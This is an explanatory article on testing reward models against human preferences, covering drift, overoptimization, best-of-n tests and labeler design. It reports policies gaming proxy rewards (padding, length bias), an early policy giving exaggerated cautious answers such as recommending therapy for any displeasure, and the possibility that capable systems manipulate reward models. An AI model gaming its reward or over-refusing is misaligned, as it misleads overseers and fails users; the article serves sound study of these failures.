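# Checking reward-model rankings against human preferences

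## What a reward model ranks and what drift means

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs as a stand-in for human preference. Developers build one because they need to evaluate far more outputs than people could read. People judge a sample, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then use its scores in place of human judgments to guide the AI system. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants. The language model that produces the outputs is called the policy, and developers use the scores to train it or filter its outputs.

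The arrangement works only while the reward model ranks outputs roughly as people would. That agreement can decline over time, which is called drift, even while the reward model's scores stay high or rise. Developers therefore run human checks, planned rounds in which people judge outputs the reward model has already ranked, and compare the two rankings.

### From human comparisons to scores

The procedure still follows the pattern that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected several summaries of each Reddit post, some from the current policy, some from earlier models, and one by the person who wrote the post. Hired labelers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The team published 64,832 of these comparisons. For the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries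 and added an output layer that produces a single number.

Comparisons are convenient because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They do need a rule that turns choices into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

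The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6. The difference is 1.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 80%. If the scores were equal, it would be 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.22 if the labeler picked A and 1.62 if the labeler picked B, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

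The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore never fix the absolute level of a score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't tie the level for one prompt to the level for another. A rising average score is weak evidence of anything if the prompts have changed.

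### What developers do with the scores

One use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. It is partly meant to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that humans had judged in the reward model's training data.

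The other use is best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. The policy draws n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters here, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them, because the algorithm weighs those gaps against the penalty. Both methods favor outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n can make this worse, since a larger sample is more likely to include an output that the reward model overrates.

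An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, can now fill the role of a reward model by supplying preferences or scores directly. It often works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes their spread into training on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical scoring method. Each criterion has a positive weight if it describes something wanted and a negative weight if it describes something unwanted, and the judge marks each as present or absent. The reward is the weight of the wanted things present plus the weight of the unwanted things absent, divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric for a medical answer might give +3 for the correct dose, +2 for saying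 when to see a doctor and −1 for padding. An answer with the correct dose, no mention of when to see a doctor and no padding would earn (3 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

A prompted judge's version or instructions can change, even if it has no comparison data of its own that could go out of date. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that research on rubric rewards has consistently treated the choice of judge model as a fixed implementation detail.

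### Score, stated preference and quality

People who discuss whether a reward model is "right" may have any of three things in mind: the model's score, the preference people state when shown two outputs, or the quality those same people would see in the outputs with enough time and knowledge. For example, one answer to a question about a drug might be fluent and detailed but give the wrong dose, while another is terse and correct. A labeler with two minutes and no knowledge of pharmacology may well pick the fluent one, and a reward model trained on such labels will score it higher too. The score then matches the stated preference, but both favor the worse answer.

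Something like this happened in an earlier OpenAI project on learning from human feedback, where the labelers thought the resulting summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had set the standard, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

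A human check compares a reward model's score with the preferences people state. It measures quality only as far as the judges can recognize it, and they make mistakes. The judges are also not the people the system serves. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes RLHF as relying on the hope that labelers in a controlled setting want what later users want.

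The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward model's score becomes a target when developers use it for training or selection.

### Drift and its four sources

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human evaluation when the stream of cases changes. More broadly, drift also includes changes to the judge and to the people. In this broader sense, it has four possible sources: the policy produces new kinds of output, the prompts change, the reward model or its instructions change, or the human judges and their standard change.

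A reward model can therefore drift even if its weights don't change. Drift is a fall in agreement between the model's rankings and human judgments of a particular set of outputs, so it can also happen when the outputs or the human judgments change.

**New outputs from the policy** are the source of drift most specific to reward models, because training against the model's scores changes the outputs it has to score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early demonstration in Atari games, where the true score is on the screen. A new agent trained from scratch against a fully trained, frozen reward model. During training, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the actual game score plummeted. Other researchers have since measured the same divergence in language models.

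A reward model that cannot be right everywhere ends up fitted to the kinds of responses in its training comparisons. Once the policy produces different kinds of responses, that fit is no longer the best one, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited labels on the old kinds of responses may not fix this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that overoptimization, pushing the policy so far towards high scores that true quality stalls or falls, is hard to detect without labeled examples of the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

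Prompts may change because users start asking about different things or a product opens in a new country. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of prompts from that of outputs. They took one fixed reward model and a set of human comparisons of English summaries of posts, then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs on which the reward model gave the higher score to the summary the human chose.

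| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

This reward model's accuracy fell more than three times as much with new outputs as with new prompts. Some of that loss may come from the translation, since a clumsy translation can spoil the summary that people had preferred in English. The reward model is also old and small. In deployment, the two changes usually happen together, because new prompts lead to new outputs.

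Kleinkop and colleagues show that a judge's error can rise suddenly when the stream of conversations changes. Their judge scored e-commerce chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, and an automatic procedure periodically rewrote its prompt so that its scores would match human ratings. Between two rewrites, with the judge and prompt both fixed, the team switched to a stream with a different mix of good and bad conversations. In one configuration, the judge's median error rose from 0.38 points in the last 51 conversation turns before the switch to 0.67 in the first 51 after it. Its error went from 54% below that of the original, untuned prompt to 8% above it. The switch was artificial, and each figure is a median over only three streams.

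**A new reward model or new instructions** can change the standard for judging outputs, even if whoever made the switch didn't intend that. The change can be large. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same scientific papers. The share of papers they would accept fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while rerunning the same version changed the decision on at most five papers. A judge that becomes uniformly stricter may still rank outputs in the same order. In that case, the lower scores would break fixed thresholds but not affect best-of-n selection. The ranking can also change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching only the judge from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave the same score to 93% of all proposals.

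A newer version of a model may be better or worse than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five version updates of LLM essay graders and finds that agreement rose in two, fell in two (one only slightly) and showed an inconclusive change in the fifth. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose with one update and fell by more with the next. The graders ran on a hosted platform where the model behind a name can change, so a developer may get an update without asking for it.

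A judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions as well as its weights. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the same request. On all four tasks, the verdicts agreed less across wordings than across repeats of one wording, and on two of the tasks the drop met the benchmark's threshold for practical significance. A stricter judge and a worse policy both lower the scores, so they look the same from outside. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell them apart.

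**Changes in labelers or standards.** A team may hire different labelers or rewrite the labeling guidelines. The same labelers may also change their minds, sometimes because of the outputs they are reading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this as "criteria drift" in a study where nine experienced developers revised their criteria while grading language-model outputs. Some at first failed any output that listed an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. A reward model that matched the first rule would not match the second, even though the model itself had not changed.

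It is less clear how far standards move over weeks. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with the same human-written idea included in both. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency). Between rounds, the team tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared after they adjusted for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. But the average change was 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10, with a confidence interval that included zero. The study is better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards moved in one direction, and a check that counts inconsistency as drift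 will raise false alarms.

### Score calibration is a different question

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for every pair. Score calibration means that these probabilities match how often people prefer the favored output. For example, if the reward model predicts an 80% preference for a set of pairs, people should prefer the favored output in 80% of them. The last column of the table above shows the average gap between the predicted and observed shares, so lower is better.

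A reward model can rank outputs well but be badly calibrated. Doubling every score in the earlier example raises the difference between A and B to 2.8, which the formula turns into 94%. The order of the outputs is the same, but if people prefer A 80% of the time, the prediction is now overconfident. Calibration can also improve as ranking gets worse. When LeVine and colleagues translated only the posts, accuracy fell by two points and calibration improved. When they scrambled the summaries with random word changes, light scrambling led to poor calibration because accuracy dropped faster than confidence. With heavy scrambling, the reward model was often wrong, but calibration was excellent because its confidence was correspondingly low.

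A good calibration figure cannot replace a human check of the rankings, and computing the figure requires human verdicts anyway. The term "recalibrating" can also be confusing. Kleinkop and colleagues use it to mean rewriting a judge's prompt until its scores are closer to human ratings, which improves agreement but doesn't necessarily make any stated probability more accurate.

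## How optimization separates scores from human judgment

Developers usually test a new reward model on human comparisons held out of its training data. If it agrees with people on 75% of those pairs, that figure applies to typical outputs of the models that supplied the comparisons. Developers then use the reward model to find outputs with unusually high scores, and it often agrees with people less on those outputs. One cause is selection, which favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The other is distribution shift, a change in the kinds of outputs that the reward model scores.

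### Choosing high scores also chooses errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple version of the selection problem. Let X be the true reward of an output, and let Z be an error that has nothing to do with its quality. The reward model's score is X̂ = X + Z. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward of an output with score x is

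E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If that share is one half, outputs that score 3 points above average are 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error.

For example, if X and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the reward model gives the better output in a random pair the higher score 75% of the time. If we draw 10 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, the reward model overrates it by about 1.1 points on average. With 100 outputs, it overrates the top-scoring one by about 1.8 points on average. The errors across all 100 still average roughly zero, so a test on random outputs would show no bias.

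High-scoring outputs are also harder to rank against each other because their scores are close together, so a small error can reverse the order. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported this kind of drop in accuracy in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their final reward model agreed with people on 74% of held-out pairs of replies from an early chat assistant, compared with 70% for replies from assistants that used best-of-n selection and 67% for those from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model's training data included all three kinds of reply, so unfamiliar outputs probably don't fully explain the drop.

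Selection makes scores too optimistic, but in this simple model expected true reward always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall at high scores. The errors may have violated the formula's assumptions, or there may have been another cause. They think it was mainly distribution shift.

### Training changes the outputs

If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths that the comparisons never covered, where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example, but they also report seeing optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

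Bai and colleagues ran into a similar problem with harmlessness. Some of their early policies gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside the range.

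*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a toy problem to show how a reward model fitted to a policy's early outputs fails on later ones. Each "output" is a point on a plane, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too simple to reproduce the whole surface. It accurately ranked pairs of points near the starting policy. As the policy moved towards higher scores, the model's accuracy on the new points quickly fell, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Refitting the reward model to the same comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce, improved accuracy near that policy without new labels. This supports the idea that the model had been fitted to the wrong region.

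The evidence from language models is less clear. On Reddit summaries, with another reward model as the judge, the reweighting method raised a small policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. But the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%. About two thirds of the full method's gain in that run came without any correction to the reward model.

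### Measuring the gap with a simulated judge

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes human judgments at many levels of optimization. The differences can be small, so each level needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

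They measured how far optimization had moved the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the optimized policy produces output y, π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The logarithm is natural. KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the starting policy rarely produced.

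For best-of-n selection, nobody needs to measure KL, because it follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If an output scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's outputs, best-of-n makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, ignoring ties. With n = 10, an output at the very top becomes 10 times as likely and a median output becomes about 50 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of n × u^(n−1) over the outputs that best-of-n selects gives the formula.

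Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of KL, d = √KL. They found that the average gold score under best-of-n, measured as a gain over the starting policy, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Both constants depend on the proxy, including its size and how much data it was trained on.

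The table below gives a worked example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for convenience, not measured by Gao and colleagues.

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. A developer who watched only that score would choose n = 60,000, which gives a smaller true gain than n = 10 and requires 6,000 times as many outputs. The true gain is also fairly flat near its peak. It falls by only 5% between n = 148 and n = 1,000, which a small human check could easily miss.

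Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which probably fails very close to the starting point because its slope is infinite there. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

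"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line fitted them poorly. If the gold score's initial slope, α, is lower than the proxy's slope, the paper attributes the difference to selection on noise. It attributes most of the gold score's later decline, β, to distribution shift. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under optimization. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

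In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at a given KL. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### What happened with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already run a smaller experiment of this kind with human labelers. They trained several summarization policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. The labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

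Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with human preference. One of the over-optimized policies had a KL of 250, compared with about 10 for best-of-60,000. This is the most direct human evidence for the rise and fall in the simulations, but it comes from one task and one early reward model.

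Stiennon and colleagues also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same average score, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found a similar result with their gold model.

Older automatic metrics have the same weakness. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE for best-of-n selection, with n up to 2,048, human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only by imitation, but on about 50%, the rate expected by chance, of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. That policy wasn't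 trained to maximize ROUGE, so a metric can become worse at predicting human preferences just because the outputs have changed.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data, while those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Calibration became less reliable at higher scores.

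To study this without collecting more human judgments, researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to score the results. In one run, the two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger. Because both models were trained on the same kind of data, they may share mistakes that this method would miss.

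The team then asked crowdworkers to chat with two versions of the assistant at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The workers judged that training improved the assistant, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, saw a decline.

Overoptimization explained only part of the gap. The predictions came from replies to a fixed set of prompts, whereas the workers held new conversations. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on those conversations, its average scores were much closer to the workers' verdicts, so a large part of the gap came from the change in conversations. A developer who compares training scores with human preferences on different prompts can easily confuse the effect of the prompts with overoptimization. The remaining disagreement is better evidence about the reward model, because the model and the workers judged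 the same conversations.

Bai and colleagues think their reward models become less reliable at high scores because there are too few comparisons in that range. They retrained the models on fresh human data about once a week.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found a formula for the effect of optimization but no equally simple one for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, if M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL that the policy may use, the gain in true reward can be at most

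σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across outputs, and p is the probability that a given output is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The gain stops growing when either K or the data runs out. In theory, optimizing beyond a KL of roughly log(pM) produces no further gain.

The data limit how good the policy's outputs can be because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit a particular prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other output, since the model treats each output's quality as independent of the rest. At best, the policy can pick the best of about 2pM candidates. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best candidate grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Real reward models can generalize from one answer to similar ones,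 so assuming independence is a strong simplification.

The growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with only 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%.

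With noisy labels, the fit of √(log M) fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. With noiseless labels and larger proxies, √(log M) did better in statistical tests. The results are strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might not have the same effect.

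The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each output at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Because this proxy already discounts high scores for the errors that selection would introduce, the average score of the selected outputs always equals their average true reward. The decline in real systems must therefore come from reward models that fall short of this ideal, such as those that score unfamiliar outputs too confidently.

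### What a simulated judge cannot show about people

Gao and colleagues point out that their simulation leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. People can misjudge what they read, but the simulation treats the gold reward model's labels as correct by definition, so it cannot detect this mismatch.

A gold model also labels the same comparison the same way every time. Aouad and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by adding random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Random noise tends to average out as the dataset grows, but human labelers often err in the same direction, for example by favoring a fluent style, and collecting more labels doesn't remove a shared bias.

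The gold and proxy models may also be too similar. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the team warns that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to the real world. If both models overrate the same outputs, the gold score can keep rising after people have started to prefer something else. The gold model is also a reward model trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so heavy optimization may lead the policy to produce outputs that the gold model can't score reliably either. Both problems could make the simulated peak come later than the human one.

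Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. They cautioned that their formulas might not hold for more capable systems that can do this.

The human experiment by Stiennon and colleagues supports the general shape of the curve, but it doesn't establish where the peak will fall in other settings, because α and β depend on the judge, reward model and data. To find where human preference peaks for a given policy, a developer has to show people outputs from several levels of optimization, including levels beyond the one they plan to use.

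## Choosing the outputs, the judges and the schedule

The failures a human check can find depend largely on which outputs people compare. For example, suppose 1 answer in 20 is padded, and the reward model always ranks padded answers above the others while people always rank them below. On all other pairs, the reward model and people agree 75% of the time. Only about 10% of random pairs contain a padded answer, so agreement on random pairs would be about 68%, which would not look unusual. But about 96% of groups of 64 answers contain at least one padded answer, so best-of-64 would nearly always return one. If people compared the best-of-64 answer with a random one from the same group, they would prefer the random one more than 90% of the time.

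### Which outputs to show

Random pairs of outputs from a wide mix of prompts and models measure average agreement. They can reveal a broad decline, such as one caused by a new version of an LLM judge. But they rarely include the high-scoring outputs that selection favors, and if the mix includes older models, the result partly reflects outputs that the system no longer produces.

Pairs from the current policy, on the prompts users now send, test the reward model on the outputs it has to score. They also tend to be harder to judge. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries by the same trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient labelers compared an imitation-trained model's summary with a human-written one. A reward model may therefore agree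 with people less on current pairs than on an old test set even if it hasn't drifted. The fairer comparison is with earlier rounds that used the same kind of pair.

Pairs from one policy can also hide a flaw that all its outputs share. If the policy now pads every answer, no pair compares a padded answer with a concise one. Adding some outputs from an earlier policy restores that comparison.

A developer can also choose pairs by the gap between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 means that about 95% of people should prefer the higher-scoring output, while a gap of 0.2 means only 55% should. In 50 pairs with the large gap, people should reject the reward model's choice two or three times, so 15 rejections would clearly indicate a problem. In 50 pairs with the small gap, they should reject it 22 or 23 times even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Large gaps are therefore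 good for finding confident mistakes. But many of those pairs contain a good answer and an obviously bad one, so high agreement on them doesn't show that the reward model can order several good answers. Testing that ability takes a much larger number of small-gap pairs. If a sample has extra pairs of either kind, the developer needs to reweight it before calculating an overall agreement rate.

Checking pairs of outputs on which two automatic scorers disagree is an efficient way to find errors, because whichever output people prefer, one of the scorers ranked that output lower. But checking only these pairs misses any mistake that both scorers make, so the check should include some pairs on which they agree.

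To test for a particular bias, a developer can construct pairs that differ in one respect, though this only works for biases that someone has already thought of. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model had a bias towards length that wasn't shown by the overall figure.

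All of these samples compare answers to the same prompt, but developers also use scores to select training data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, test this use by selecting a fixed share of a large pool of responses by score and measuring the quality of the selected set with separate ratings. In one group of experiments, the reward model that ranked answers to the same prompt most accurately selected a lower-rated set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating. They also subtracted each prompt's estimated average score from the scores of six open reward models and two closed LLM judges. This kept the order within each prompt the same, so a check based only on same-prompt pairs would have shown no change, but the selected responses were less helpful.

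### The best-of-n test

The most direct way to check selection is to show a person, for each prompt, the reward model's best-of-n pick and a random one of the other n − 1 outputs, without saying which is which. The result is the share of comparisons that the reward model's pick wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

If the scores had nothing to do with human preference, the pick would be just another random draw and would win half the time. A win rate below 50% means that the reward model selects against human preference. A win rate near 50% may mean that the reward model adds nothing, that the n outputs are almost identical, or that the judges are guessing. Mixing in a few pairs with an obvious difference can show whether the judges are paying attention.

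This win rate can't be compared directly with agreement on random pairs. In the earlier model, where quality and error contribute equally to the score, the reward model orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time. Its best-of-10 pick beats a random alternative about 84% of the time, because the gap in scores is usually larger. A best-of-10 win rate of 75% would therefore be lower than expected for that reward model. Repeating the test with different values of n, such as 4, 16 and 64, shows whether picking from more outputs still helps. If the win rate falls as n grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to outputs that people like less than some lower-scoring ones.

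Asking people to rank a whole group gives similar information. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a reward system for writing and roleplay that an AI agent revises during training. To check the system's scores on writing, they had judges rank groups of four responses to the same prompt and recorded where the system's top choice came in the judges' ranking. If the top choice has an average rank of r, its chance of beating a randomly chosen response from the other three is (4 − r)/3. Random selection gives an average rank of 2.5, or a 50% win rate. A full ranking also tests the order of the lower three responses, which the best-of-n test ignores.

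The best-of-n test has other limits. It measures only the improvement over chance, so both outputs may be poor. It also doesn't test outputs from a policy trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and those outputs may be unlike any of the n draws.

Published studies use parts of this design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares a best-of-8 pick with the average of all eight candidates, but its judges are two other reward models, which may share the first one's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare best-of-8 summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy, in about 1,800 pairs, but they collected these comparisons to train later reward models, not to test the one that made the selection.

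### The comparison task

A judge who knows which output scored higher may be influenced by it, so the task should hide the scores and the names of the models. Li and colleagues also hid where each response came from, and looked at the logged scores only after the judges had finished ranking a batch. The outputs should appear on screen in random order. If judges favor the output on the left and the reward model's pick always appears there, their bias looks like agreement with the reward model. Random order turns this bias into noise, and recording the order lets researchers measure the bias.

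Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Judges forced to choose between two equally good outputs will pick at random, but if ties are too easy to choose, judges may use them to avoid hard decisions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models act on values they have stated, told annotators to use ties sparingly, and only if both responses reflected the values about equally well or neither was clearly better. Stiennon and colleagues instead used a 9-point scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, and left out indifferent answers when they calculated agreement. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If a reward model's pick wins 40 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30, its win rate is 55% with ties counted as half a win and 57% with ties dropped. A developer who changes the rule between rounds can therefore shift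 the win rate slightly even if the judgments stay the same.

With written criteria, judges know what to do when an output is better in one way and worse in another. The summarization labelers' list began with whether the summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, and ended with style. Items nearer the top generally counted for more. Criteria for a check should not just repeat the rubric behind the reward, because judges would then overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. Li and colleagues left the reward system's rubrics out of the ranking instructions and had their judges use general standards for good writing, such as whether the response met the request and avoided unsupported detail.

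A single overall preference can also hide the reason for it. Separate ratings for accuracy and style would show whether a policy's answers win because they are more correct or only because they read better. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7, and a summary with any claim that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. Length should be checked separately because it can affect several ratings at once. In the same study, the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, and adjusting for length reduced people's preference for the policies' summaries by about 5 percentage points.

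The summarization team also asked labelers to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already read the post might miss. It also adds to labeling time, which is the main expense of any check. At five minutes per comparison, 300 pairs take 25 hours, or 75 hours if three people judge each pair. A shorter limit allows more pairs but favors outputs that look good at first glance. Recording the time spent on each item helps identify labelers who rush. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour, however many comparisons they finished, although new labelers had to meet a minimum speed.

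### Who should judge

Crowd workers can judge many outputs quickly and are a reasonable choice when any careful reader can see the difference. Domain experts are necessary when quality depends on knowledge that most people lack, such as the correct dose of a drug. Users know what they wanted from the system, but they often can't tell whether a fluent answer is correct, and those who leave ratings may not be typical. Trained labelers apply one standard consistently, but that standard comes from whoever trained them.

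Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers and then wrote the instructions. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met a minimum level of speed and agreement. After that, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool shared with other labelers, so the team could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. Researchers occasionally answered the same questions. They also held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and they fired the lowest-performing labelers.

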